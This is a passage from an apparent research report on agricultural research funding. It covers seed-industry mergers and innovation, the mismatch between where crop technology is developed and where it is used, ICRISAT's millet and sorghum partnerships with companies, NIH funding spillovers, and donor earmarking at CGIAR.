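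The finding on concentration is weak reassurance because its margin of error is wide. In the simplest version of the OECD's test, going from eight equal-sized companies to four, which doubles the concentration index, is associated with about 28% fewer new varieties, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of more than half to a rise of nearly a fifth. With 52 markets, the test could easily have missed a serious effect.

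The OECD acknowledges that its count measures innovation imperfectly. A company can list a variety in one country and sell it in many, so the figures overstate innovation in some markets and understate it in others. The count also depends on whether a company releases many specialised varieties or a few that grow well almost anywhere. A new variety takes about ten years to develop, so the listings from 2013–17 mostly reflect decisions companies made before the latest mergers.

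More basically, the count treats all varieties alike, so it can miss changes in the direction of research. If companies replaced a disease-resistant wheat programme with another weedkiller-tolerant rapeseed, the number of new varieties might not change. The OECD's test also covered only crops that already had commercial seed markets in Europe, where farmers grow few genetically modified crops.

The OECD also found that markets where public breeders had a larger share produced fewer new varieties. A public share one percentage point larger was associated with about 1.6–2% fewer new varieties, although only one of the two estimates was statistically significant. Public breeders may discourage companies, or they may release fewer varieties relative to the area planted with their seed.

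American evidence is also mixed. The average farming district had 16.7 maize varieties on sale in 2011, up from 6.5 in 1996, although the industry consolidated in those years. A study of 115 companies between 1976 and 1999 found that those that merged did not go on to produce significantly more new varieties. This weakens the companies' usual argument that they need to merge to innovate, but it does not show that merging did harm.

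### The case against Dow and DuPont

After an investigation, the European Commission (2017) reached a firmer conclusion about Dow and DuPont. It found that their merger, as first proposed, would have reduced innovation in pesticides as well as competition on price and choice. Chemistry World's *To satisfy competition concerns, DuPont will swap crop protection R&D assets* reports that only three other companies worldwide, BASF, Bayer and Syngenta, worked on pesticides all the way from discovery to sale. The merger would therefore have cut the number of such companies from five to four.

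In March 2017 the Commission approved the merger on condition that DuPont sell major parts of its pesticide business, including its global research organisation. The American company FMC bought them. According to *Understanding the new frontier for merger control and innovation* (Forbes, Hughes and Sangha, 2018), this was the first time the Commission had made a merging company sell its global research organisation. *What's new in innovation?* (2017), a commentary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, notes that the Commission's emphasis on innovation was somewhat novel and drew significant criticism.

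American regulators used similar reasoning. DuPont sold the leading weedkiller for broad-leaved weeds in winter wheat, and Dow had recently introduced a competitor. The Department of Justice argued that this rivalry had led to better products and that their merger would end it. In the case of Bayer's purchase of Monsanto, it pointed out that Bayer's soybeans, which tolerate a different weedkiller, had been taking customers from Monsanto. Bayer had to sell its soybean business and the research behind it to BASF.

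The Commission's decision is compatible with the OECD's test, because the Commission dealt with pesticides and two particular rivals, while the OECD compared whole seed markets. The Commission was also forecasting the effects of a merger that regulators changed before it happened, so nobody can check its conclusion against events. The decision is a good argument for protecting rival research teams in large markets such as wheat weedkillers, but it has little bearing on crops that neither company worked on.

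### Research after the mergers

MacDonald and colleagues, writing for the United States Department of Agriculture, added up crop research spending by the seven largest seed companies and the companies they had bought. Spending grew from under $2 billion in 1990 to over $7 billion in 2014, then fell, and had partly recovered by 2021. The fall began before any of the three big deals closed, so the mergers cannot have started it.

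Sales followed almost the same path. As a group, the companies have fairly consistently spent about 10% of their farm revenue on research. Fuglie found that private farm research began to grow faster after 2003, when crop prices were rising and farmers had more to spend on seed and chemicals. If the mergers had greatly weakened the incentive to do research, the 10% share would probably have fallen, and there is no clear sign that it did. But the totals don't show which projects merged companies closed or whether they moved money between crops. MacDonald and colleagues say there is still little evidence on how many rivals an industry needs to keep innovating.

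Gene editing, which changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, may affect small crops more than another merger would, because it could shorten breeding. Access to it depends on patents, and in 2017 DuPont's seed business and the Broad Institute, an American research centre, agreed to jointly license their main gene-editing patents for farm use, so that other breeders could get both from one place. Cheaper research lets a project pay for itself with fewer sales, which could bring some vegetables and minor grains within reach of small companies. It does much less for cassava or millet, because their growers mostly plant what they have saved.

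## Do new crop technologies suit only the places where research is done?

Even a cheap, unpatented seed helps only if it does well in the farmer's own fields. Crops face different pests in different regions, and breeders work mostly on the pests near them. Companies engineered maize to be toxic to the corn rootworm, a costly American pest, but not to other animals, so it is less effective against the maize stalk borer in Kenya. CGIAR's evaluation service points out that a newer rootworm maize, which switches off one of the insect's genes, will make the world's richest fields even more productive and so widen the gap with the poorest.

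Economists disagree about how much such cases matter. Some think the most important ideas work almost anywhere, so poor countries will catch up once farmers can get new technology. They think governments should concentrate on removing barriers such as poor roads or import rules. Others think a technology suits the conditions its inventors had in mind. If so, productivity would still differ between countries even if every farmer could get any seed, and closing the gap would require changing the direction of research.

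Moscona and Sastry tested this second view, which economists call the inappropriate technology hypothesis, across the world's crops. In the 2025 version of their paper, they estimate that mismatched technology explains 15–20% of the differences in farm productivity between countries. Moscona (2026) lists the paper as conditionally accepted by the *American Economic Review*. The 2022 version gives detailed figures for each step of the argument.

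### Measuring how unlike two places are

The data come from the Crop Protection Compendium, a reference work in which experts have gathered the published research on the insects, fungi, viruses, bacteria and parasitic plants that attack crops, all called pests here. It records which crops each pest attacks and where it lives, so the economists could compare the pests of, say, maize in Kenya with those of maize in the United States.

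They used a method from ecology to turn each comparison into a single number, the pest mismatch. A simple index of this kind divides the number of pests a crop has in both countries by the geometric mean of its pest totals in each, then subtracts the result from one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that maize has 40 pests in one country and 90 in another, with 30 in common. The geometric mean of 40 and 90 is 60, so the mismatch is 1 – 30/60, or 0.5. If wheat has 25 pests in the first country and 36 in the second, with 24 in common, its mismatch is 0.2.

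The study relies on differences between the two crops within the same pair of countries. Poverty, distance or a shared language would affect trade in maize seed and wheat seed alike, so if the countries exchange many wheat varieties but few maize varieties, pests are a more likely reason.

### Which pests do inventors work on?

To see whether research focuses on local pests, Moscona and Sastry searched the world's farm patents in biology and chemistry for the names of pests. A third of the patents mention at least one. Slides by Moscona (2023), based on the 2022 version, show that inventors give some pests more attention than others.

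| Patents compared | Average number per pest |
|---|---|
| Patents by a country's own inventors, pest present in that country | 1.7 |
| Patents by a country's own inventors, pest absent from that country | 0.1 |
| Patents worldwide, pest present in the United States | 57.2 |
| Patents worldwide, pest absent from the United States | 11.1 |
| Patents worldwide, pest found only in the United States | 42.1 |
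| Patents worldwide, pest found only in India | 1.9 |
| Patents worldwide, pest found only in Brazil | 1.0 |

Inventors everywhere concentrate on the pests around them, and most inventors work in a few rich countries. These two facts are enough to produce the worldwide bias, even if nobody intends to neglect Africa.

A patent count is a rough measure of research effort. Some patents mention a pest only in passing, and American companies may patent minor improvements that an Indian institute would only publish. American farmers also spend more on seed and chemicals, so companies would have reason to work on their pests wherever the laboratories were. Patent counts alone cannot separate the effect of market size from the advantage of working near the problem. The difference matters to a funder because moving a laboratory to Nairobi would bring researchers closer to Kenyan farmers' problems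 but would not increase what those farmers spend.

### Seed that stays at home

The economists next checked whether mismatch stops seed from spreading to other countries. The International Union for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants, an intergovernmental body that oversees breeders' rights, gives each registered variety an identifier. With these identifiers, the economists could follow a maize variety from the country that first registered it to every other country where its owner later sought protection.

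They then compared crops within pairs of countries, allowing for how many varieties of each crop the country of origin produces, how much demand the receiving country has for that crop, and how closely the two countries are connected overall. In their most cautious estimate, pest mismatch reduced the transfer of varieties by 30% for the median crop and pair of countries, so most of the transfer that would occur between places with the same pests still happens.

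Nearly all of the effect comes from mismatch with the three countries that produce the most varieties of a crop. Mismatch with those countries had about thirty times the baseline effect, while mismatch with the rest had no clear effect. This is roughly what one would expect if a few countries supply most of the varieties worth importing, since a Kenyan farmer loses little by having different pests from a country that breeds hardly any maize.

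These records have a serious gap because they leave out the many African countries that do not grant breeders' rights. Moscona and Sastry filled part of it with a CGIAR project's data on improved varieties in Africa, which show that fewer new varieties arrived where mismatch with the leading countries was greater. The 2022 version also uses World Bank household surveys from eight African countries, and finds that farmers were less likely to plant improved seed for crops with greater mismatch. The surveys are useful because they record what farmers planted, whereas a registration shows only that a company thought a market was worth protecting.

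### What else could explain the harvests?

If the best seed for a crop suits some places better than others, farmers should grow more of that crop in the places it suits better. The 2022 version compares the output of each crop in each country with that crop's mismatch with the leading research countries. When mismatch was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher, output was 0.43 standard deviations lower. The comparison adjusts for differences in overall output between countries and between crops.

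An obvious objection is that places unlike the American Midwest may simply be bad places to grow maize. Poor soil, heat or especially destructive local pests would then reduce the harvest whatever American breeders did. Moscona and Sastry tried to rule this out in several ways:

- They allowed for the yield that each crop should reach in each country given its soil and climate, according to a model from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization.
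- They allowed for the direct damage done by each pest and for many other features of the land, using a statistical method that picks out the ones that matter.
- They repeated the calculation with the mismatch to every other country in the world in place of the mismatch to the leaders. On average, mismatch with an ordinary country made no difference.
- They compared states within India and within Brazil, so that national policy towards a crop could not explain the result.

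The estimates stayed similar in all the checks. The third check is the most persuasive, because if mismatch were only a sign of poor land, it is hard to see why it would matter so much which country a place differed from.

The compendium relies on published research, so a country with few plant scientists probably has pests that nobody has recorded. If experts there have studied export crops more closely than food crops, the comparison between crops could be wrong. Pests can also travel with traded seed, so two countries that have long exchanged maize seed may share maize pests. Neither problem would easily produce the pattern within India and Brazil, but both make the size of the effect less certain.

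### When breeding moved to the tropics

All of these comparisons cover a single period. A stronger test is to see what happens when the leading research moves, because soil and climate stay much the same while the place breeders are targeting changes. The Green Revolution provides such a test because it moved breeding to centres in Mexico, the Philippines and elsewhere in the tropics.

Suppose a country shares most of its rice pests with the Philippines but few of its maize pests with Mexico, while the reverse is true of its neighbour. If the new varieties worked equally well everywhere, the two countries would gain about equally from rice and about equally from maize. If pests matter, the first country should gain more than its neighbour from rice and less from maize.

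Moscona and Sastry found that farmers adopted more modern varieties, and production grew more, where a crop's pests resembled those at the centres that bred it. This is the study's most direct evidence on steering. Public and charitable money moved breeding to new places, and the effects reached farmers' fields, so the programme did more than pay for work that would have happened anyway. But the centres' work was also biased towards places with pests like their own. A farmer whose pests differed from those in Mexico was in a position a little like that of the Kenyan farmer whose stalk borers American companies had overlooked.

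The result also counts against the strongest claims for Borlaug's strategy of wide adaptation. A short wheat variety might respond to fertiliser almost anywhere and still succumb to a local fungus. The early failure of imported varieties in Africa fits the same pattern.

The donors did not choose their sites at random, which weakens the test somewhat. They worried most about hunger in Asia, where governments also spent heavily on irrigation and fertiliser. Spending that helped all of a country's crops cannot explain why some gained more than others, but extra fertiliser for rice alone might. An irrigated rice district with pests like those in the Philippines would then have done well partly because the new varieties suited its pests and partly because it had more water.

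### When the lead moved to the United States

The second shift went the other way, with American companies leading the new work on genetically modified crops from the 1990s. Moscona and Sastry found that production since 1990 has grown more where a crop's pests resemble those in the United States. Seed companies paid for most of this work, while donors and governments had paid for the centres, but the pattern was the same in both shifts.

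This suggests that public money lets a funder place research where no company would have, which helps farmers in similar conditions but not farmers everywhere. The effect of that choice can also weaken. If the most productive breeding moves to Iowa while the tropical centres' budgets stay flat, new seed will increasingly suit places like Iowa, even if the centres work as well as ever.

### What the 15–20% depends on

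To link harvests to productivity, the economists built a model of world farming. Farmers choose which crops to grow and whose technology to use. Inventors choose how far to adapt a technology to each environment. Adapting it to their own is easier because they have test fields, plant samples and colleagues who know the local pests. The economists call these advantages local spillovers.

Any new technology is partly general and partly specific to a place. Suppose a new maize raises yields by 30%, with 10 percentage points coming from a sturdier stem and 20 from resistance to American pests. A country that shares half of those pests might gain about 20%, and a country that shares none would still gain 10%. If most improvements were general, like the stem, a mismatch in pests between countries would hardly matter. The economists set the size of the specific part to match their estimates of how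 mismatch affects production. They took their figures for how farmers and buyers respond to price changes from other studies.

They then imagined a world in which researchers knew as much about the neglected pests as about those in the leading countries, perhaps because donors had paid for the missing research. In the 2022 version, mismatch reduces average farm productivity by 58% compared with that world and explains 15% of the gap between countries at the 75th and 25th percentiles of productivity. In the 2025 abstract, mismatch explains 15–20% of productivity differences between countries, and the abstract no longer mentions a worldwide loss.

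The 58% figure is hard to take literally because it implies that farms would be about 2.4 times as productive without mismatch, a larger gain than Gollin and colleagues credit to the whole Green Revolution. The economists describe the scenario as deliberately extreme, and the figure is better read as a sign that the problem is large than as a gain that research funding could achieve.

Mismatch's estimated share of the yield gap between countries is more believable than the estimated worldwide loss. If two countries' yields differed by three tonnes per hectare, mismatch would account for roughly half a tonne. This is less than the worldwide loss might suggest because many fairly productive countries also have different pests from the leaders, so removing mismatch would raise their yields too.

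That leaves at least 80% of the gap to other causes. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, list mismatch with weak schooling, poor management, barriers to adoption and a shortage of credit as things that slow the spread of new technology. Several of these may hold back the same farmer. Maize that resists the stalk borer would do little for a family that can't borrow the money to buy the seed.

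### Where should the next centre go?

The model can also estimate where new research would help the most people. A good research site has pests that also affect many other farms and that few scientists study. On this basis, Moscona and Sastry recommend India, China and parts of sub-Saharan Africa for what they call a "Second Green Revolution".

Some of this may happen without donors. Brazil, Russia, India and China are doing more farm research, and their pests are more like those of the least productive countries than rich countries' pests are. The model therefore predicts that this research will, on balance, help the least productive countries. It could replace part of the research that poor countries or charities would otherwise have to fund. Climate change may have a similar effect. As pests spread towards the poles, breeders in rich countries will have to deal with some that now mainly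 affect warmer places, and the resulting seed could offset a little of the damage from heat.

These forecasts assume that scientists in a new place will work on that place's problems. Brazil has tested this with Embrapa, a public research corporation that the government founded in 1973 to develop technology for local conditions. Akerman, Moscona and colleagues (2025), in *Public R&D Meets Economic Development*, gathered the résumés of all of Brazil's agricultural scientists and found that Embrapa moved research towards staple crops and Brazil's own ecology. The paper's 2026 version finds no decline in productivity among scientists who changed subject.

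The economists measured Embrapa's effect on farms using two facts: its laboratories opened at different times, and its research suited some districts better than others. Yields rose in the districts that its research suited, and farmers there planted more of its varieties. The clear gains came only in the staples that Embrapa worked on. If the government had just put laboratories where farming was about to boom anyway, yields of most crops should have risen.

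Using a model, Akerman and colleagues estimate that this public research raised Brazil's farm productivity by 110% and returned 17 times its cost. More than half of the gain came from spreading the laboratories across many ecological zones instead of putting them all in one hub. For developing countries' national programmes, Alston and colleagues' adjusted figure was a return of about 10 times the cost.

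This is the best evidence that a funder can reduce location bias by supporting research in more places. It does not independently support the pest study, since Moscona and Sastry worked on both papers and the two share an approach. Brazil is also unusually large, and its national budget can fund research across many climates. A small African country could not afford a laboratory for each of its climate zones.

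## Can public money change what companies research?

Embrapa changed the direction of Brazilian farm research by deciding what its own scientists worked on. A public funder cannot direct companies' research in this way, and companies spend about nine times as much on crop research as CGIAR spends on everything. A small public programme can have a large effect if it draws some of that company money towards neglected problems, but it achieves less than its own results suggest if companies withdraw from the problems it takes on.

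### The parent lines of American maize

In the 1930s George Sprague, a breeder at Iowa State University, combined 16 inbred lines of maize into one breeding population. The university's breeders then spent decades repeatedly crossing its best plants with one another. They released the inbred lines B14 in 1953, B37 in 1958 and B73 in 1972 from this population. A good hybrid needs two unrelated parents, and the Iowa lines made excellent seed-bearing parents. In the 1970s farmers across the Corn Belt grew the cross between B73 and Mo17, a public line from Missouri.

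Companies could breed from these lines too. Pioneer crossed B37 with a public line from South Dakota, crossed the offspring back to B37 twice, and in 1984 obtained legal protection for the result. *Genomic variation within the maize stiff‐stalk heterotic germplasm pool* (Bornowski, Michel and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that perhaps 70% of the breeding material in commercial hybrids in 1990 relied on close relatives of six lines, all produced by public breeders. *Minnesota Corn Breeding History* (Troyer and Mikel, 2010) calculates that breeders used University of Minnesota lines in 30.6% of the seed for the 1975 American crop. Half of that share came from one line, A632, which descends from Iowa's B14.

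According to DTN Progressive Farmer's *Publicly Funded Plant Breeding Provides Invaluable Research* (2023), hundreds of seed companies started by trying to improve on public lines. Public research clearly drew in private investment here, but this is weak evidence that it steered companies, because hybrid maize was already the crop on which they could earn most. The public lines mainly made it cheaper for companies to do what they already wanted to do. Public breeders also released wheat varieties that companies could use as parents, but private wheat breeding grew much less because farmers could replant the harvest instead of buying seed.

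### Millet hybrids for poor farmers

Pearl millet in India is a better test because companies had less reason to be interested in it. Farmers there grow it mostly on dry land without irrigation, and many eat much of what they harvest. Yet Pray and Nagarajan (2009), in *Pearl Millet and Sorghum Improvement in India*, report that by the late 1980s companies were spending as much as the public sector on improving the crop.

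Public breeders had first solved the problem of producing hybrid millet seed in bulk. Millet flowers are tiny and contain both male and female parts, so seed growers cannot remove the male parts from a whole field as they do with maize. Instead, they grow a male-sterile line, whose plants produce no pollen, beside a normal line, so that all the seed on the sterile plants is hybrid. Developing a parent line can take up to nine seasons. India's public programme released the first millet hybrid in 1965. ICRISAT, the CGIAR centre for dry tropical regions, later bred sterile lines that resisted downy mildew, a disease that had helped cut India's millet harvest by 57% in 1974–75.

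ICRISAT and the Indian institutes gave companies parent lines for free. Apart from a few hybrids from multinational companies, every private millet hybrid of the late 1980s had at least one ICRISAT parent. Companies also had steady sales because each hybrid eventually lost its resistance to the disease and farmers had to replace it.

Companies earned little of what the new seed was worth. Estimates based on yield trials from 1986–87 suggest they kept about 6% of the gain when farmers switched from public to private millet hybrids, and at most 18.5% for sorghum, far below the 30–50% that American companies kept on hybrid seed. But even 6% could be enough if companies got the parent lines for free. As a made-up example, suppose a hybrid is worth $100 million, so the company collects $6 million. Breeding the parent lines costs $5 million, and choosing, testing and launching the best cross costs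 another $3 million. If the company has to pay for both, it loses $2 million and drops the project. With free parent lines, it makes $3 million and goes ahead.

Free lines were only one cause. The government also trained seed companies and let them sell seed without official certification, and from the mid-1980s it admitted large Indian and foreign companies it had previously kept out. But the number of companies breeding sorghum and millet had already risen from four in 1970 to ten in 1985, before most of that opening. Pray and Nagarajan wrote for an IFPRI project that set out to document successes, so their case is weak evidence of how often this works. Even so, it is the best evidence in crop research for the fourth link of steering, because companies put their own money into a poor farmers' crop after public breeders had made it cheaper to improve.

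### A consortium that companies pay to join

In 2000 ICRISAT began to charge companies for access, on terms set out in its *Hybrid Parents Research Consortia* (2009). Each company signs a renewable five-year agreement and pays an annual fee. The breeding lines stay in the public domain, and public institutions get them free at every stage of development. A committee of company and ICRISAT representatives, chaired by a company representative, advises on the research. Membership grew from nine in 2000 to 50 in 2008, by which time there were separate groups for sorghum, pearl millet and pigeonpea.

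The fees were small. Pray and Nagarajan report that 14 companies initially pledged a total of $109,000 a year, an average of less than $8,000 each. By the end of 2005 the consortium had raised a little over $2 million. The money mattered to ICRISAT because its core funding for breeding was shrinking.

Companies also influenced what the public centre researched. ICRISAT had once concentrated on open-pollinated varieties, which farmers can replant without losing much yield. By the late 1990s it had cut that work sharply in Asia and moved to breeding hybrid parents. Mula, Rai and colleagues (2007) explain in *Public-private partnership and impact of ICRISAT’s pearl millet hybrid parents research* that the change was meant to match the priorities of national programmes and the fast-growing private seed sector. The choice was reasonable because hybrids yield more and companies were good at getting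 them to farmers. But companies have the least reason to breed varieties that farmers can replant, so the change reduced public work on the most neglected part of the problem.

An outside evaluation that ICRISAT commissioned in 2015 surveyed 563 millet growers in three states. ICRISAT (2019) summarises the results.

| State | Area under consortium members' hybrids, 2013–14 | Fall in growing cost per 100 kg of grain | Estimated benefit per year |
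|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat | 75% | $3.46 | $39.5 million |
| Uttar Pradesh | 62% | $1.97 | $39.0 million |
| Rajasthan | 49% | $2.49 | $55.2 million |

The summary is unclear about whether the percentages are shares of all millet land or only of land under hybrids, in which case the coverage would be smaller. The evaluation calculates the benefits by comparing these hybrids with other seed, so it does not show what companies would have bred without ICRISAT. According to the evaluation, most of the benefit goes to consumers, because millet prices fall as harvests grow. This is compatible with Pray and Nagarajan's finding that farmers got over 90%, because that figure divides the gain only between farmers and seed companies. Many of the consumers are poor, and some are millet growers themselves.

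### The driest quarter

Companies served many poor farmers, but not the ones on the worst land. The arid zone of north-western India has about a quarter of the country's millet area and gets only 150–350 mm of rain a year. Farmers there have no other cereal to turn to. Bidinger, Yadav and Weltzien Rattunde (2009), in *Genetic Improvement of Pearl Millet for the Arid Zone of Northwestern India*, found that these farmers had not adopted hybrids, even though new varieties covered more than 90% of the millet land in some other areas. Breeders had used parents poorly adapted to the zone. The hybrids yielded no more than traditional millet there and failed too often in bad years. Farmers also needed plenty of straw to feed their animals in the dry season.

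Average yields in the zone were only 100–300 kg per hectare, which limited what a company could earn from seed. A hybrid that raises yields by 20% adds 200 kg of grain on a field that produces a tonne, but only 40 kg on one that produces 200 kg. The farmer with the poorer field can therefore pay much less for seed.

Public breeders worked on the gap. ICRISAT and Indian institutes studied how the zone's farmers chose their seed, and Indian breeders developed an open-pollinated variety, CZP 9802, from four local millets. In official trials it produced 25–58% more grain than the standard varieties in drought, and about the same in good conditions. In January 2026, 45 years after India approved its first private millet hybrid, the government announced RHB 273, a publicly bred hybrid for areas with less than 400 mm of rain. CGIAR's *ICRISAT and ICAR Announce Release of the World’s First Three-way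 Pearl Millet* reports that it yielded 13–27% more than regional varieties in trials at 30 sites. Trial yields averaged about 2,230 kg per hectare, many times the yields that Bidinger and colleagues describe on the zone's farms, so farmers may see a much smaller gain.

The price of seed is another obstacle. In *Pearl millet cultivars developed for A1 zone*, Singh, Sankar and Satyavathi want state seed corporations to produce more affordable hybrid seed for this zone and ask companies to take a "more sympathetic approach". Their appeal to sympathy suggests that profit has not been enough of an incentive for companies.

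Sorghum has a similar divide between seasons. Hybrids cover more than 90% of India's rainy-season sorghum, but farmers still plant over 80% of the post-rainy-season area with a traditional variety, Maldandi, or with M-35-1, a selection from it released in 1930. Public and private breeders neglected the post-rainy-season crop until the 1990s, and biology then made it difficult to improve. Pioneer bred two hybrids that yielded 30% more than Maldandi, but farmers without irrigation have been reluctant to risk money on hybrid seed.

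ICRISAT has since set up a consortium with eight seed companies in eastern and southern Africa. CGIAR's *ICRISAT and local seed companies to build a seed industry* explains that most seed companies there have no breeders of their own, and those that do prefer maize and other cereals that sell quickly. Free parent lines are much less useful to a company with no breeders to cross them. India, by contrast, already had many seed companies and a large market of farmers used to buying seed.

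### Drought-tolerant maize for Africa

In some partnerships the company supplies the technology. The best-known example in African farming is Water Efficient Maize for Africa, which began in 2008 with $47 million from the Gates Foundation and the Howard G. Buffett Foundation. The African Agricultural Technology Foundation, a non-profit in Nairobi, managed the project. CIMMYT, CGIAR's maize and wheat centre, contributed maize that tolerates African droughts. Monsanto contributed breeding lines, breeding methods and inserted traits, and the national programmes of Kenya, Mozambique, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda tested the results.

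Monsanto agreed not to charge royalties on seed for small farmers in these countries. The foundation could pass the hybrids to local seed companies on the same terms, so seed prices did not have to cover Monsanto's research costs. Monsanto gave up little, because it had developed its drought trait, a bacterial gene, for American maize growers and would have sold little of it to poor farmers in Africa.

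Kenyan companies began selling the conventionally bred hybrids in 2013. The inserted traits took much longer to reach farmers because each country had to approve them. In 2018 South African regulators rejected a Monsanto maize that combined the drought trait with others because they found too little evidence that it worked as claimed. A successor project, TELA, added Nigeria and Ethiopia, and in 2024 Nigeria released maize with traits for insect resistance and drought tolerance.

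The project gave African breeders material they probably would not have got otherwise. The project is weaker evidence that public or charitable money changed Monsanto's own research, because donors paid for the African work and the main traits already existed. A company may willingly share a finished technology but never start a project for the same farmers.

### Prizes for use

Pull funding could in principle give companies a reason to start research. In 2012, Australia, Britain, Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation launched AgResults, which ran a series of contests that paid companies for results. They hired a research company, Abt Associates, to evaluate the contests independently.

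A contest in Nigeria aimed to reduce aflatoxin, a poison from a mould that grows on maize. Buyers can't see the poison, so they don't pay more for grain without it. Public scientists had developed Aflasafe, which spreads harmless strains of the mould to displace the poisonous ones. AgResults paid companies $18.75 for each tonne of treated maize they collected from small farmers, and the evaluators found that use of Aflasafe rose greatly. A contest in Zambia offered to pay millers for selling meal from maize rich in vitamin A, but few took part and the donors closed it early.

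Both contests rewarded companies for spreading something that public researchers had already invented, so they tested adoption more than company research. Still, the Nigerian result shows that a payment can create a market for a quality buyers can't see. Whether that market lasts after the payments stop depends on whether buyers learn to test for the poison or governments require testing.

A prize for an invention that does not yet exist has to be much larger than the cost of the research, because the company may fail and lose that money. If a company thinks it has a one-in-four chance of success, a $60 million project needs a prize of more than $240 million. Another company may win first, which lowers the chance further.

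### Do public and private research rise together?

These cases are few, and researchers often choose to study successes. National totals avoid that problem but are hard to interpret. In the United States, private spending on plant breeding rose by 1,300% after inflation between 1960 and 1996, while public spending hardly changed. The USDA Economic Research Service's *The Seed Industry in U.S. Agriculture* attributes the private growth largely to hybrid maize and stronger property rights. Companies' share of soybean breeding spending rose from 6% in 1970, the year Congress strengthened breeders' rights, to almost 25% in 1984, which fits this explanation.

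Public research may have affected private spending more than it first appears, because a publicly bred crop line can be useful to companies for decades, as B73 was. Private spending in 1990, for example, may have depended on public work from the 1950s. Comparing public and private budgets year by year would miss that. It could also suggest a causal link where none exists, since high crop prices encourage both governments and companies to spend more.

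Keith Fuglie and Andrew Toole reviewed the economic studies in 2014 and concluded that public farm research has mostly complemented private research instead of displacing it. But the OECD's comparison of European seed markets found fewer new varieties where public breeders had a larger share. Part of the difference is probably due to what public breeders supply, since companies can build on a parent line but have to compete with a finished variety.

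Health research provides a stronger test because some of the money is allocated almost by chance. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the largest American funder of biomedical research. Its review committees, most of which cover a scientific subject, rank applications. Its institutes, most of which are responsible for a group of diseases, then fund applications largely in order of rank until the money runs out. A good project can miss out because it faced strong competitors in its committee, while a similar project in another committee gets funded. Some research areas therefore receive more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise.

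Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used these accidents to measure the effect of the money. They linked grants to the resulting papers, and those papers to the company patents that cited them. An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to a net increase of 2.3 company patents. *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version, gives 3.1 patents in the research area that received the money.

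The study is good evidence that public research leads companies to invent more, but patents are a rough measure because many never become a treatment. The study also did not measure what companies spent, so it cannot show how much of their own money they redirected.

### Where the results end up

About half of the patents that Azoulay and colleagues traced to NIH money were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. These benefits in other fields, which economists call spillovers, strengthen the case for public funding, because a company that paid for the same research could not have charged for most of those other uses.

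Spillovers to other diseases make it harder to aim the money, though. If half of the 2.3 patents from a $10 million grant concern other diseases, the funder gets only about 1.15 patents for the disease it chose, at about $8.7 million each. That is still a good result for a funder who wants medical progress of any kind, but it is expensive for one who cares about a single neglected disease. Companies also decide which findings to develop, and they are likely to choose the most profitable uses. The millet companies did something similar when they used free parent lines to breed hybrids for the better land.

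Half is still far more than chance would produce, given how many diseases there are. But labelling research as applied may not make it much more likely to lead to patents. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology press release about a related study, reports that about 35% of disease-oriented grants led to patents, compared with 30% of other grants.

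Public funders may find it easier to target research at a particular crop than at a particular disease, because many crop breeding results are useful in only one kind of place. A discovery about how cells divide can help with dozens of illnesses, but a millet that survives on 200 mm of rain is of little use on irrigated land, so companies can't sell it in richer markets. Funding this kind of research is therefore more likely to help the intended farmers but less likely to attract company investment, because those farmers can pay the least.

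### The cost of changing subject

A funder also has to find scientists willing to do the work. Researchers who change subjects lose some of the value of the skills, equipment and reputation they have built up. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers compared the text of NIH calls for applications on specific topics with scientists' earlier work, and estimated how much more money it took to attract applicants whose work was further from the topic. Even a small change of topic required a substantial increase in the funding a scientist could expect. The extra cost may still be worth paying, because the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists.

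Making grants bigger doesn't have the same effect. In Myers and Tham's survey, professors who imagined receiving a larger grant were slightly more likely to expand existing projects, while those who imagined a smaller one were slightly more likely to try something less related to their current work. Myers and Tham also describe an earlier study that compared leading biomedical scientists on NIH grants with others on larger, longer and less restrictive grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity. The Hughes scientists were more likely to change direction, but they chose the new direction themselves.

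It may therefore be cheaper to pay people who already work close to a neglected topic, or to train new ones, than to persuade established scientists to switch. ICRISAT could hire breeders to work on millet and sorghum and keep them on those crops for years. Private companies in India later benefited from these breeders as well as from their seed, because former ICRISAT and university scientists helped small companies develop their own hybrids.

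## Why do public research systems fail to keep to their purpose?

ICRISAT's breeders could stay on millet and sorghum for years because donors kept funding the centre and let it decide what to work on. Neither is secure now. Donors attach conditions to most of the money they give CGIAR, the network ICRISAT belongs to. CGIAR also has many more goals than in 1971, and a programme can close because one government changes its mind. Farmers know best whether the breeders' work is useful, but they have little influence over these decisions.

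### Who chooses the projects?

Alston and colleagues report that the share of CGIAR's money that donors gave without conditions fell from about 80% in 1971 to 50% in 2000. Since 2010 it has been very low. The rest is earmarked, meaning that donors give it for a named purpose and centres cannot move it to other work.

CGIAR divides donations into channels it calls windows. It can spend Window 1 money on any of its programmes, while Window 2 donors choose the programme. These two windows make up the pooled budget. Window 3 money and direct grants go to single centres, often for particular projects.

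CGIAR (2025) expects its pooled budget for 2026 to receive $104 million in untied contributions and about $94 million in earmarked ones. It also expects $9.7 million from a 2% fee on Window 3 money and direct grants, which implies that about $485 million will arrive outside the pool. On these figures, only about 15% of new money is untied, although some centres may be able to spend part of their Window 3 money fairly freely.

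Earmarking may not affect how a research centre divides its budget until donors earmark more for a crop than the centre would have spent on it anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a centre has $100 million and wants to spend $60 million on wheat and $40 million on millet. If donors earmark $20 million of the budget for wheat, the centre can add $40 million of its unrestricted money and still have $40 million for millet. If they earmark $85 million for wheat, millet can get at most $15 million.

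CGIAR tries to limit this effect. When it plans a year's work, it adds untied money to each programme's earmarked money to reach a target budget. It also lets donors direct no more than half of their pooled contributions to particular areas of work within a programme, except for gene banks. These rules do not apply to the much larger sums outside the pool.

In the Food Security Leadership Council's *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (2026), the Council's Cary Fowler and Shaun Coffey of Australia's Crawford Fund argue that donors follow fashions and favour small projects with quick results. Few donors want to pay for laboratories, data systems or permanent staff, so core functions decline. Fowler and Coffey want each donor to give at least 75% of its regular contribution as general support.

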